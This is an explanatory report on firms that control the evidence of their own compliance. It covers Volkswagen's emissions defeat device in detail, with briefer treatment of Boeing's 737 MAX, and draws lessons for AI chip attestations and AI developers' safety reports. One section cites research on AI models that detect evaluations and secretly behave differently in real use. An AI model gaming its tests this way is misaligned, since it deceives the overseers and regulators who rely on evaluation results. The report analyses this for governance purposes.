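# When manufacturers control the evidence of their own compliance: Volkswagen, Boeing, and lessons for AI chips and AI developers

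## What compliance evidence is and who can control it

Compliance evidence is the set of measurements, documents and findings that a regulator uses to decide whether a product or a firm meets a rule. Regulators rarely produce all of it. The regulated firm knows the product best and has the laboratories and engineers, so in many industries it supplies much of the evidence. The German carmaker Volkswagen and the American aircraft maker Boeing both worked under such arrangements, and in both cases the arrangement failed. These failures bear on the newer question of how far governments can rely on evidence that the makers of AI chips and AI models produce about themselves.

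Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls at full strength only during the test. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The cars were dirtier than Volkswagen had led buyers to believe, and people near the roads breathed the extra pollution. The EPA had relied on Volkswagen's test results and on its own laboratory tests, which followed the same published patterns every time.

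Boeing sold the 737 MAX airliner with flight software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the pilots could not recover. The crashes killed all 346 people on board, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the aircraft in March 2017, relying on Boeing's safety assessments and on Boeing employees who made many of the official findings on the FAA's behalf.

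### Five steps from a rule to a verdict

Standards bodies call the general activity conformity assessment: showing that a product fulfils specified requirements. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace it from the requirements through testing and a decision to surveillance afterwards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft international standard, has a similar sequence that starts with selecting what to examine. For the question of who controls the evidence, five steps are enough:

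1. Someone chooses what to measure, including the test conditions and the sample.
2. Someone makes the measurement.
3. Someone records the result and reports it.
4. Someone judges whether the result meets the rule.
5. Someone checks again once the product is in use.

A firm can control one of these steps and none of the others. Carnahan and Phelps use the example of an electric coffee pot. A standard meant to ensure electrical safety is inadequate if it covers only the cord, because the heating element can also give a shock. Suppose the maker persuaded the standards committee to require testing of the cord alone, then had no influence over the later steps. An independent laboratory tests the cord honestly and writes a truthful report. A safety authority correctly finds that the cord meets the standard, and every year an inspector buys pots from shops and tests the cords again. The maker controlled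 only one of the five steps, but a dangerous pot is on sale with accurate documents showing that it meets the standard.

In a second version of the example, the authority writes a proper standard that also covers the element, but the maker chooses the one pot that goes to the laboratory and builds it with special care. This time, an inspector who buys pots from shops will find the fault. A later check can therefore make up for a biased sample or a false report, but only if it does not repeat an omission in the original test. If the inspector tests only cords, more inspections will not reveal a faulty element.

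The choice of what to measure can mislead the public without anyone breaking a rule. A 2015 commentary in The Conversation called Volkswagen's software "dumb cheating" because it was plainly illegal, and contrasted it with the "smart cheating" of agreeing on test rules that make every car look good. Its example of smart cheating was carbon dioxide, where the gap between official and actual emissions of new European cars grew legally from 8% in 2001 to 40% in 2014.

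### How regulators certify cars and aircraft

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) are gases that form when fuel burns in air at high temperature. They irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Cars, trucks, aircraft and other mobile sources produced 55% of US NOx emissions in 2014, according to *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit by the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General.

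To measure a car's emissions, a technician drives it on rollers in a laboratory. An electric motor connected to the rollers imitates the speed and resistance of a road, and bags collect the exhaust for analysis. The technician has to follow a fixed schedule of speeds. The basic US schedule, which imitates city driving, lasts 1,874 seconds, and regulations prescribe how fast the car must speed up and slow down throughout. Four other schedules cover motorway driving, aggressive driving, hot days with the air conditioning on, and cold weather. The schedules are fixed so that two laboratories testing the same car should get the same number, but this also means that every manufacturer knows exactly what the test will look like.

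Certification is the regulator's formal decision that a product meets the rules and may be sold or used. For cars, the EPA issues a certificate of conformity. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* states that the manufacturer certifies to the EPA that its products will meet the emission limits, and that every vehicle sold in the country needs the EPA's certificate. The manufacturer applies for a certificate covering a group of models that share an engine and emission controls. It submits its own results for all the required tests and must disclose any part of the design that senses driving conditions and alters the emission controls in response. The EPA then repeats some of the tests at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, on vehicles it picks partly at random. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must test some privately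 owned ones at about 10,000 and 50,000 miles and report the results. The EPA also tests some owners' cars itself.

The FAA issues a type certificate when it finds that an aircraft's design meets the airworthiness standards, and an amended certificate when a manufacturer changes a design that already has one. The 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of the original 737, received an amended certificate, for which the rules require a new assessment only of the parts that changed and whatever those changes affect. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a car's emissions, but much of the evidence for an aircraft is analysis of which parts might fail, how bad each failure would be, and what the pilots would do about it. To check this analysis, an outsider needs the manufacturer's documents and considerable expertise.

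The FAA does not examine all of this itself. US law lets it delegate findings to qualified private people, and under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), it gave Boeing's own staff that authority over parts of the 737 MAX project. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes delegation as common practice in most countries. This report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, does not treat the extent of delegation as a danger in itself, provided that the regulator stays engaged.

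### The argument from the two cases to AI

People who take Volkswagen and Boeing as warnings for AI governance need an argument with four premises:

1. Both firms controlled key steps in producing the evidence of their own compliance.
2. That control let the breaches arise, or let them last.
3. Checks outside the firm's control would have caught the breaches at a bearable cost.
4. Chipmakers and AI developers hold comparable control over the evidence that governments would use to regulate them.

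If all four premises are true, governments should not let AI regulation depend on evidence that only the regulated firm can produce and check, though some of the premises are more certain than others.

The claim about control is the easiest to defend, though the two firms controlled different things. Volkswagen made most of the measurements and wrote the disclosures, while the EPA designed the tests and decided whether to grant the certificate. Boeing also took part in judging compliance, through its delegated staff.

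It is harder to establish whether Volkswagen escaped detection because it controlled the evidence. Volkswagen did not control the EPA's repeat tests, and its cars still passed them. The EPA told its Office of Inspector General that this happened partly because Volkswagen had not disclosed the software and because the agency had relied entirely on the standard test schedules. The auditors did not examine the agency's pre-2015 controls themselves, so this is the EPA's account of its own failure, but it fits how the software worked. Government ownership of the laboratory did not prevent the deception, because the government ran the same tests that Volkswagen had prepared for.

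Whether Boeing breached the rules at all is disputed. A 2021 audit by the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House committee took the crashes of a supposedly compliant aircraft as clear evidence that the regulatory system itself was flawed. The international panel was more cautious, noting that rules cannot cover every interaction in a complex system, so meeting all of them does not guarantee safety. Part of the problem was what the rules required people to examine.

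The Volkswagen case may make outside checks look less expensive than they usually are. The study that led to the company's exposure tested only three cars, but two of them happened to be Volkswagens, and the commentary in The Conversation attributed the discovery to luck. A regulator has to decide which cars to test before it knows which ones break the rules. A third reason the EPA gave for missing the fraud was that diesels made up too small a share of the fleet to merit special attention. Experts from outside the agency told the auditors that there had been no clear red flag.

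There was no cheap instrument that could be attached to the 737 MAX to check its compliance. The international panel had 28 members besides its chair, met in person for four weeks in total and spent two of those weeks going through certification documents that Boeing held. That effort was small compared with the harm of two crashes. But unlike a reviewer in 2016, the panel knew from the start which system to examine.

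The choice of cases also introduces selection bias, because both are famous for going wrong. Delegation was already ordinary practice when airliners worldwide averaged, by the panel's figures, one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The two failures show that evidence under a manufacturer's control can badly mislead a regulator, but they cannot show how often it does.

This report considers two kinds of evidence about AI, chip attestations and developers' safety reports. An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models, and its attestation is a signed message that identifies the chip and the software it is running, so that someone can check both remotely. (In conformity assessment, "attestation" means a formal statement that a product meets its requirements.) The message is only as trustworthy as the keys that its signature depends on, and the chipmaker normally holds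 the most important one. An AI developer's safety report, usually published when a model is released, describes the tests that the company ran for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, the safeguards it added and the level of risk it thinks remains. Typically the developer chooses most of the tests, runs them and writes up the results.

Researchers have already applied the Volkswagen comparison to AI models. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, argues that several separately documented behaviours share one structure, in which the system detects that it is being evaluated and secretly behaves differently than it does in real use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) lists the diesel scandal among past cases in which a computer system defeated an evaluation, and adds that the impulse to deceive has so far come mostly from people. Volkswagen's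 software did what its engineers had built it to do, but a developer whose model can tell a test from real use may not fully control the evidence of its own compliance.

### Fraud, omission and unseen error

People often confuse three ways compliance evidence can mislead a regulator. In a fraud, someone at the firm produces false evidence or hides the truth to deceive. In an omission, the firm has information that matters to the verdict, but that information does not reach the person judging compliance. The cause may be deceit, haste, or a belief that the information was unimportant. In an honest error, the firm believes its own evidence, but the evidence is wrong and nobody outside the firm can notice.

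Volkswagen committed fraud. According to the Department of Justice, it pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiring to mislead the EPA and its customers, obstructing justice by destroying documents, and importing the cars under false statements. But the illegal software alone would not have proved intent. The EPA told its auditors that such devices can also result from poor design, or from engineers who do not fully understand how the engine and the emission controls interact.

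Under the Clean Air Act, a firm can commit a crime by omitting information as well as by making a false statement. According to Volkswagen's plea agreement with the Department of Justice, the offence requires that the information was material and that the firm acted knowingly, so an honest mistake does not qualify.

Boeing's conduct is harder to classify. Federal prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. In a 2021 agreement, Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts in the charge. The case never went to trial. The district court granted the government's request to dismiss it in November 2025, and the Fifth Circuit left that decision standing in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The House committee gave a broader account of the causes than the criminal charge did, blaming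 faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers, and weak oversight by the FAA.

An honest error can become an omission, or even fraud, if a manufacturer finds evidence of it and withholds that evidence from the regulator. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds. A manufacturer that designed around that figure in good faith would have made an honest error that the regulator shared. But a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds and described the condition as "catastrophic", and Boeing withheld the result from the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Withholding the result was an omission, and whether it was also fraud depends on the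 intent of the people who withheld it.

Fraud, omission and honest error each call for a different outside check. To detect fraud, a regulator needs measurements that the firm cannot anticipate. To catch an omission, an outsider needs access to the firm's files, or employees need a safe way to talk to the regulator. Neither check will reveal an honest error if the outsiders accept the firm's assumptions, so catching one requires a competent person with the time to question those assumptions.

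AI models make the sorting even harder, because they can come to behave differently under test without anyone planning it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* gives an example from research on digital evolution, in which simulated organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly except during test episodes. Ferrara likewise warns of defeat devices that emerge naturally in AI systems. A developer that published good test results for such a model would at first be making an honest error. If its staff later noticed the difference in behaviour and left it out of the safety report, the developer would be in much the same position as Boeing after the simulator test.

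## The defeat device: a product that recognises its test

The EPA designed the tests that Volkswagen's diesels passed, and ran some of them itself. Volkswagen passed them by using a defeat device, which is a part or piece of software that makes a car's emission controls less effective in ordinary driving than in the official test, outside the exceptions the law allows. Those exceptions are needed to separate legitimate adjustments from cheating, because engines routinely adjust their emission controls as conditions change.

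### The legal definitions

US rules start from a broader category, the auxiliary emission control device. This is any element of a car's design that senses a condition, such as the temperature, the car's speed or the gear, and responds by switching part of the emission controls on or off, delaying it or adjusting it. Such devices are legal in themselves. One becomes a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that "may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use". Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, a 2017 analysis of defeat-device software, quote the regulation's four exceptions:

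- The official test already includes substantially the same conditions, so the extra pollution would show up in the results.
- The vehicle needs the device as protection against damage or accident.
- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
- The device applies only to emergency vehicles.

The European Union's Regulation 715/2007 uses almost the same words. Article 3(10) puts the sensing and the loss of effectiveness in a single definition, and Article 5(2) prohibits any device that meets it. The prohibition has exceptions for starting the engine, for conditions that the test substantially includes, and for devices that protect the engine against damage or accident and keep the vehicle safe to drive.

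Neither definition mentions deceit. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines burned a richer mixture of fuel and air whenever the air conditioning was on. This dealt with a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. Drivers often use air conditioning, but testers at the time left it off, so the extra pollution went unmeasured. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars. A device can therefore break the American rule even if it contains no description of the test, as long as it responds to a condition that never occurs during testing.

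### Why low NOx was expensive

A diesel engine forms more NOx when the fuel burns hot with plenty of oxygen, and more soot when it burns cooler with less. Adjusting the combustion to reduce one pollutant tends to increase the other. Manufacturers added equipment to get around this trade-off, but each piece had drawbacks.

Exhaust gas recirculation feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine's intake. This gas contains little oxygen, so the fuel burns at a lower temperature and forms less NOx. The engine also becomes less efficient and makes more soot. A filter catches the soot but restricts the flow of exhaust as it fills. About every 500 km, the exhaust has to run hot for 10 to 15 minutes to burn the soot off. In a complaint cited by Contag and colleagues, New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter could last only 50,000 miles at normal load, when the company had to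 make it last 120,000.

A NOx trap stores the gas for 30 to 300 seconds. The engine then cleans the trap by burning a rich mixture for 2 to 10 seconds, which uses extra fuel and makes extra soot. Larger engines usually inject urea solution (sold as AdBlue) into the exhaust instead, to convert the NOx chemically. This works better than a trap, but the car must carry a tank of the solution, and someone must refill it.

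Volkswagen has admitted that these costs influenced its decisions. According to the Statement of Facts in its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the US Department of Justice, supervisors in engine development realised around 2006 that they could not design a diesel that would meet the new US limits and still attract enough buyers. For the larger 3.0-litre engines, engineers at Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi wrote software that injected less urea on the road than in the test. Using less urea allowed a smaller tank, which left more room in the boot, and let the car go further between services. Buyers noticed these benefits but could not detect the extra NOx that the car emitted.

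### How the software recognised a test

The engineers took the idea for the 2.0-litre engine's defeat device from an existing Audi program called the acoustic function. In May 2006 a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues by email that the function was pure "cycle-beating", meaning that it served to recognise and defeat the official driving schedules. He or she said they could not use it in that form. Other engineers objected that autumn and took the matter to the supervisor in charge of engine development for the Volkswagen brand, who decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

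The program ran on the engine control unit, a small computer that reads the car's sensors and adjusts the fuel injection and exhaust recirculation many times a second. Contag and colleagues reconstructed its logic from the code and from the documentation of Bosch, the German company that supplied the control unit. A typical version worked as follows:

1. When the driver started the engine, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The limits were so wide (from −50 to 140°C for the temperatures) that almost any start qualified. The software then assumed that a test was running.
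2. It measured how far the car had travelled and how much time had passed since the car first exceeded a set speed.
3. It compared these figures with stored pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance that a car following a particular official test could have covered by each moment.
4. If the distance fell outside a pair of curves, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the trip.
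5. Once it had ruled out every stored test, it switched the car to road mode.

Let *d*(*s*) be the distance covered by time *s*, and let *L*ᵢ(*s*) and *U*ᵢ(*s*) be the lower and upper curves for test *i*. Test *i* is still possible at time *t* only if *L*ᵢ(*s*) ≤ *d*(*s*) ≤ *U*ᵢ(*s*) at every *s* up to *t*. The car stays in test mode as long as at least one test is possible. If the curves for a city test allow between 2 and 3 km after five minutes, covering 4 km by then rules out that test, even if the driver slows down later.

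Two simpler conditions could also end test mode: a timer that started when the driver first pressed the accelerator far enough, and a count of engine revolutions. Versions before May 2007 had only these two conditions. Later versions checked five pairs of curves, then seven, and eventually ten.

The result was a single variable, 1 for a test and 0 for the road, which other parts of the engine software used to choose between two sets of values. The choice could change how much fuel the engine injected and how much exhaust it recirculated, among other things. The car met the NOx limit in test mode, but in road mode it recirculated less exhaust, so the engine emitted more NOx and the filter collected less soot.

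The software was designed to err on the side of staying in test mode, because a car that wrongly switched to road mode in the laboratory could fail the test and expose Volkswagen. Staying in test mode on the road put extra wear on the exhaust system. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that too much time in test mode was the cause. They explained this to two supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate the software.

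The engineers solved this by having the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only after detecting a test. To make detection more reliable, they added a check on the angle of the steering wheel, since a car on rollers can follow the speed schedule without being steered. In the code that Contag and colleagues reconstructed, turning the wheel more than 20 degrees from centre for over a second ruled out a test. The check applied only to the three loosest pairs of curves. One of these was so loose that it matched ten official tests, and without the steering check it would also have matched a lot of ordinary driving.

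A supervisor approved the steering check in April 2013, after some employees had again raised concerns. Volkswagen put it into new cars, and later added it to cars already on the road through a 2014 update, installed when owners brought them in for maintenance. The company told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

### Reading the code of other cars

For their wider search, Contag and colleagues collected 963 firmware images, each a complete copy of the software in an engine control unit. They got the images from a Volkswagen website for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify their cars' engines. The enthusiasts also traded Bosch's technical documentation, which is not normally public.

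The researchers wrote a program called CurveDiff to look for the test-recognition curves. Every image contained a standard routine for reading a value off a stored curve. CurveDiff looked for two uses of this routine that had the same time value as input, read different curves, and fed their results into one check on whether the distance driven lay between the two results. It then extracted the curves, converted the speeds in each published test into distances, and compared the curves with the tests. It ignored the last tenth of each test because some curves stopped matching shortly before the end, when a switch to road mode would probably no longer have affected the results.

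CurveDiff successfully analysed 924 images and found the test-recognition code in 406 of them, or 44%. In 333 of these, at least one pair of curves was active. In the other 73, the code's values rejected every possible trip. The images covered eight years and more than a dozen models, including Audis, Seats and Skodas. The researchers did not have a random sample of cars, so the 44% doesn't estimate how common the device was on the road. They confirmed that the test variable changed the exhaust recirculation settings in at least 247 images.

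The same researchers also found a cruder device in the Fiat 500X. Its software contained two sets of rules for cleaning the NOx trap, labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". The homologation rules could start a cleaning only during the first 1,600 seconds (just under 27 minutes) of engine running, and only until the engine had burned 1.3 litres of fuel. After that, only the real-driving rules applied, and the car cleaned its trap less often. The official tests were over by about that time, so the timer could have the same effect as detecting a test without actually detecting one. Fiat Chrysler had announced in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test, and it had not acknowledged a defeat device when the researchers published.

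Volkswagen and Fiat bought their control units from Bosch, and the researchers found no sign that either carmaker had written any of the code. They concluded that Bosch had created both defeat devices and that the carmakers had enabled them by entering their own values. According to Volkswagen's agreed facts, however, its own employees designed the software with a Berlin engineering firm that Volkswagen half owned. In both accounts, a supplier knew things about the product that the regulator did not.

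CurveDiff took less than two minutes per image on average, far less than a laboratory test. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, said in a UC San Diego news release that testing cars on rollers is "just not enough anymore". CurveDiff was a start on inspecting the software as well, but the researchers already knew what Volkswagen's device looked like. The program searches for pairs of distance curves, so it could recognise only one family of cheats and would not find Fiat's timer.

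### Why the paperwork did not reveal it

American regulators had dealt with defeat devices long before this. In 1973 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting some cars with temperature-sensing switches that turned off emission controls, and the company settled the case. In 1998 seven makers of heavy truck engines settled a federal case over software that saved fuel but increased NOx during steady motorway driving, which the official test for truck engines included little of.

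The main safeguard in the paperwork required manufacturers to disclose and justify each auxiliary emission control device, so that the EPA could decide whether an exception applied. This safeguard let the EPA assess a doubtful device only if the manufacturer listed it.

Volkswagen left the hidden software out of its certification applications. Its Michigan office prepared the applications, its California test centre tested the cars, and a company representative signed a statement that all the vehicles had been tested in line with good engineering practice. Employees also met the regulators and explained the emission controls at length, but did not mention that the engine could pass only with the software. Supervisors knew that the cars would not have been certified if the applications had been honest.

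Bosch's documentation would not have made the device obvious either. Contag and colleagues reproduce pages from an 8,771-page document describing one 2009 version of the software. The diagram for recognising a test appears on page 3,102, under the name "acoustic condition".

The table applies the five steps from a rule to a verdict to Volkswagen's American diesels.

| Step | Who controlled it | How the defeat device survived it |
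|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure | The EPA set the driving schedules; Volkswagen chose which auxiliary devices to disclose | Engineers stored the published schedules in the car |
| Measuring | Volkswagen for most tests, the EPA for its repeat tests | The car ran in test mode in both laboratories |
| Recording and reporting | Volkswagen | The application omitted the software |
| Judging the result | The EPA | Officials decided on an incomplete application |
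| Checking cars in use | Volkswagen and the EPA each tested some owners' cars | The standard schedules triggered test mode again |

Volkswagen could deceive the EPA without falsifying a reading in either its own laboratory or the agency's, because its engineers could predict the test in full and only Volkswagen could complete the list of auxiliary devices. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road, where the engineers could not predict the test conditions.

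### Thermal windows: a hard case

Few people would defend software that compares a trip with the official test schedules, but a "thermal window" is harder to judge. Many diesels recirculate exhaust at the full rate only within a certain range of outside temperatures. The European laboratory test of the time took place at 20 to 30°C, well inside that range, but much of Europe is below 20°C for most of the year.

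Manufacturers defend these windows as engine protection. The risk is real, because in cold air recirculated exhaust can leave soot and condensation in the valves and coolers, and a blocked valve can damage the engine. But almost any reduction in emission control reduces wear on some part of the engine, so a broad reading of the exception would leave little prohibited.

The Court of Justice of the European Union read the exception narrowly. In December 2020, in a French criminal case about software that recognised the approval test, it ruled that the exception covers only sudden and exceptional damage, not the ageing or clogging up of the engine. In July 2022 it ruled on a thermal window that Volkswagen had introduced in the software update meant to remove its original defeat device. Exhaust recirculation was fully effective only between 15 and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. The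 court held that this was also a defeat device, because Europeans ordinarily drive in colder weather and at higher altitudes. A manufacturer could justify it only if it prevented an immediate risk of engine damage serious enough to make driving dangerous. Even then, the exception could not cover a device that had to operate for most of the year.

In 2020 an English High Court judge readily ruled that Volkswagen's original software was "indeed a defeat device" under the EU regulation, according to Just Auto's *UK court rules Volkswagen cheated emissions tests*. The case the court decided in July 2026 was much less clear. About 1.6 million owners of diesels from many manufacturers had brought claims, and none alleged a device identical to Volkswagen's. Only about seven of the roughly 40 disputed devices were alleged to recognise the test. The others included thermal windows and settings that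 changed at high engine loads.

In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, the judge found both sides' positions extreme (Cockerill, 2026). The owners argued that emission controls should work about as well on the road as in the test, even at −15 or 40°C. By that standard, a slight, momentary reduction in exhaust recirculation at −10°C would be illegal, and nearly every diesel of the period would contain a defeat device. Some of the manufacturers' arguments would have allowed almost anything as long as the car passed the test.

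Cockerill decided the case on the question of purpose. The regulation describes a device that senses conditions "for the purpose of" changing the emission controls, and she read this as requiring a purpose related to the test. According to the High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the objective purpose of making the controls work better when it senses that feature. Showing that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough. Both sides had agreed that these cars did not have to meet the test's emission limits outside the test.

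The judge also said that, on a broader definition of a defeat device, she would have counted temperatures from 3 to 30°C as normal. A thermal window that closed at 15°C would then reduce emission control in normal weather, and only the requirement of a test-related purpose would keep it from being a defeat device. Her view of the engine-protection exception was close to that of the Court of Justice. The manufacturer had to prove that the exception applied, and the risk of damage had to be immediate and create a specific hazard on the road.

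*Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others* (Constable, 2026), a later ruling on the timetable, describes two devices that failed even her narrower legal test. A Mercedes program controlled the coolant temperature using a timer that, within the official test's temperature range, ran slightly longer than the test itself. In some Peugeot and Citroën cars, the engine could split each main injection of fuel in two. This setting coincided with the most demanding part of the official test and operated for one second in a road test. Its main purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but the judge still found that it recognised the test, because the way it worked gave the most benefit there. She also found that the Mercedes device did not make the emission controls less effective, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026).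 "Defeat device" is an odd name for such a device, since the definition refers to reduced effectiveness.

The choice of definition greatly changed the results. The court found prohibited devices in three of the 20 sample cars it examined. By the claimants' count, the judge's findings would have raised that number to 12 under the broader definition. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm acting for owners, objected that the judge had declined to follow several key decisions of the Court of Justice, leaving British law at odds with the law in much of Europe. After Brexit, she was free to depart from those decisions.

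The two approaches also require different evidence. If reduced emission control in normal driving is enough to establish a breach, an outsider can gather much of the proof by measuring a car on the road. If the device must also have a test-related purpose, road measurements can only raise suspicion, and someone has to examine how the manufacturer set up the software. For the English trial, experts reinstalled the original software in the sample cars, tested them in laboratories and on roads, and wrote more than 10,000 pages of reports. Even so, the judge found none of the methods for isolating the effect of one setting on NOx entirely satisfactory.

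Constable paused most of the claims but let those against Mercedes go on to a trial about compensation. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that the company has argued there that its customers lost nothing. On 8 October 2026 the High Court refused the owners permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). Their lawyers intend to ask the Court of Appeal directly for permission.

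## How measurements outside the manufacturer's control exposed Volkswagen

The road tests that exposed Volkswagen began as an attempt to show that diesel cars could be clean. By 2011, researchers in Europe had found that diesels there emitted several times the permitted NOx on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, wanted to test diesels sold in the United States, where limits were stricter, to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) recounts the project's origins.

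The ICCT invited proposals in November 2012. A team at West Virginia University offered a plan with several options, budgeted at about $194,000, and received about $69,000. The team planned to work in West Virginia and northern Florida but went to southern California to find suitable cars. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator, had a certification laboratory there and ran the official tests on two of the three cars. Without those tests, the team could not have shown that the same cars passed in the laboratory.

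### Three cars on public roads

Between March and May 2013, the team tested three cars: a Volkswagen Jetta with a NOx trap, a Volkswagen Passat with the same 2.0-litre engine but urea injection, and a larger BMW that also used urea. The original study, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), calls them only Vehicles A, B and C. The team rented the Jetta and the BMW and got the Passat from a private owner, so no manufacturer had selected or prepared the cars. None showed a fault code.

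Each car carried a portable emissions measurement system. A meter fixed to the exhaust pipe measured the flow of exhaust, and a heated tube carried a sample to an analyser inside the car, which measured the concentration of NOx. Multiplying the concentration by the flow gives the grams of NOx emitted each second. Adding these up over a trip and dividing by the distance gives grams per kilometre, the unit used for the European limits (the American limits are in grams per mile).

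The team took care that the equipment did not distort the results. A separate petrol generator powered the instruments, so they put no electrical load on the engine. In the Jetta, the equipment and the two people on board together weighed 305 kg, about as much as four adults. The team also ran the portable system alongside CARB's laboratory instruments while the Passat was on the rollers. Over the official city test, the laboratory instruments measured 0.018 g/km of NOx and the portable system measured 0.015 g/km.

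The five routes were a motorway route in Los Angeles, city-centre routes in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a climb from the suburb of Ontario to Mount Baldy. The downtown Los Angeles route followed, with small changes, the streets that officials had used to develop the city test. The table gives average NOx emissions in g/km and, in brackets, each average as a multiple of the 0.043 g/km limit.

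| Route | Jetta | Passat | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles motorway | 0.614 (14) | 0.344 (8) | 0.048 (1.1) |
| Downtown Los Angeles | 0.989 (23) | 0.809 (19) | 0.070 (1.6) |
| Mount Baldy | 1.505 (35) | 0.671 (16) | 0.409 (10) |
| San Diego | 1.480 (34) | 0.675 (16) | not driven |
| San Francisco | not driven | 0.815 (19) | 0.053 (1.2) |
| Official city test on rollers | 0.022 (0.5) | 0.016 (0.4) | not tested |

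On two trips up Mount Baldy, the Jetta emitted 1.38 and 1.63 g/km of NOx, an average of 1.505 g/km, or 35 times the limit of 0.043 g/km. Over the 59 km route, it released an average of about 89 g of NOx per trip, while a car at the limit would have released 2.5 g. The soot filter was cleaning itself during the higher-emission run, which raises NOx, but the other run was still 32 times the limit. One run in San Diego, also with the filter cleaning itself, reached 1.72 g/km, or 40 times the limit.

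In downtown Los Angeles, the Jetta emitted 45 times as much NOx per kilometre as it had in CARB's laboratory, although the official test schedule simulates a similar trip. The comparison favoured the car, because the laboratory test included a cold start, when the exhaust treatment hardly works, while the team began every road test with a warm engine.

The BMW served as an accidental control. It drove most of the same routes with the same type of gas analyser, and its emissions stayed close to the limit everywhere except on the mountain. This made it hard to blame the instruments or to argue that no diesel could keep its emissions that low in Californian traffic.

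The results depended heavily on the route. The team also drove the Passat almost 4,000 km, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged about six times the limit, but fell below it on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control set to about 120 km/h. A test confined to those stretches would have missed the problem. The instruments were less dependable on the road than in a laboratory, and cold and rain restricted the gas measurements to about 60% of that journey.

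Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested possible reasons why the Passat was so much dirtier than the BMW: a different control strategy, a different or undersized catalyst, or a decision to inject less urea so that drivers could refill the tank less often. They also warned that three cars were too few to support conclusions about diesels in general. American law set no on-road limit for passenger cars at the time, so the readings alone did not prove a violation. They showed that two of the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory, and regulators still had to find the cause.

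### Sixteen months of explanations

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, the month the team presented them at a workshop. The final report followed on 15 May. CARB, working with the EPA, asked Volkswagen to explain the difference and ran more tests of its own.

Volkswagen engineers formed a task force to prepare the answers. According to facts the company later agreed with the Department of Justice, task force members told a supervisor in April 2014 what Volkswagen might have to pay if regulators found the defeat device, including a fine for every car. Supervisors decided to conceal the device while appearing to cooperate. On 1 October, employees gave CARB a presentation that blamed driving patterns and technical issues.

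In December 2014 Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall to update the software, which was supposed to solve the problem. CARB began checking the result in May 2015. It told Volkswagen in a letter of 18 September 2015 that the update had reduced emissions somewhat, but that NOx on the road was still far higher than it should have been. The updated car now failed some of the official test cycles.

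CARB then reproduced the problem in the laboratory by running a car on rollers through the second phase of the official city test over and over. Although each repetition was standard, the run as a whole soon no longer resembled any official test. NOx emissions rose as the run went on because the car was not injecting enough urea. CARB gave Volkswagen these findings on 8 July 2015.

By then Volkswagen wanted to sell its 2016 models, which needed new certificates, and the regulators threatened to withhold them. Senior supervisors in Germany received a briefing on 27 July. On 5 August two employees met a CARB official in Michigan and again did not disclose the device. Supervisors then approved a script that would have continued the concealment at a meeting in California on 19 August. An employee at that meeting ignored the script and told CARB that some of the cars treated their emissions differently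 on the rollers than on the road.

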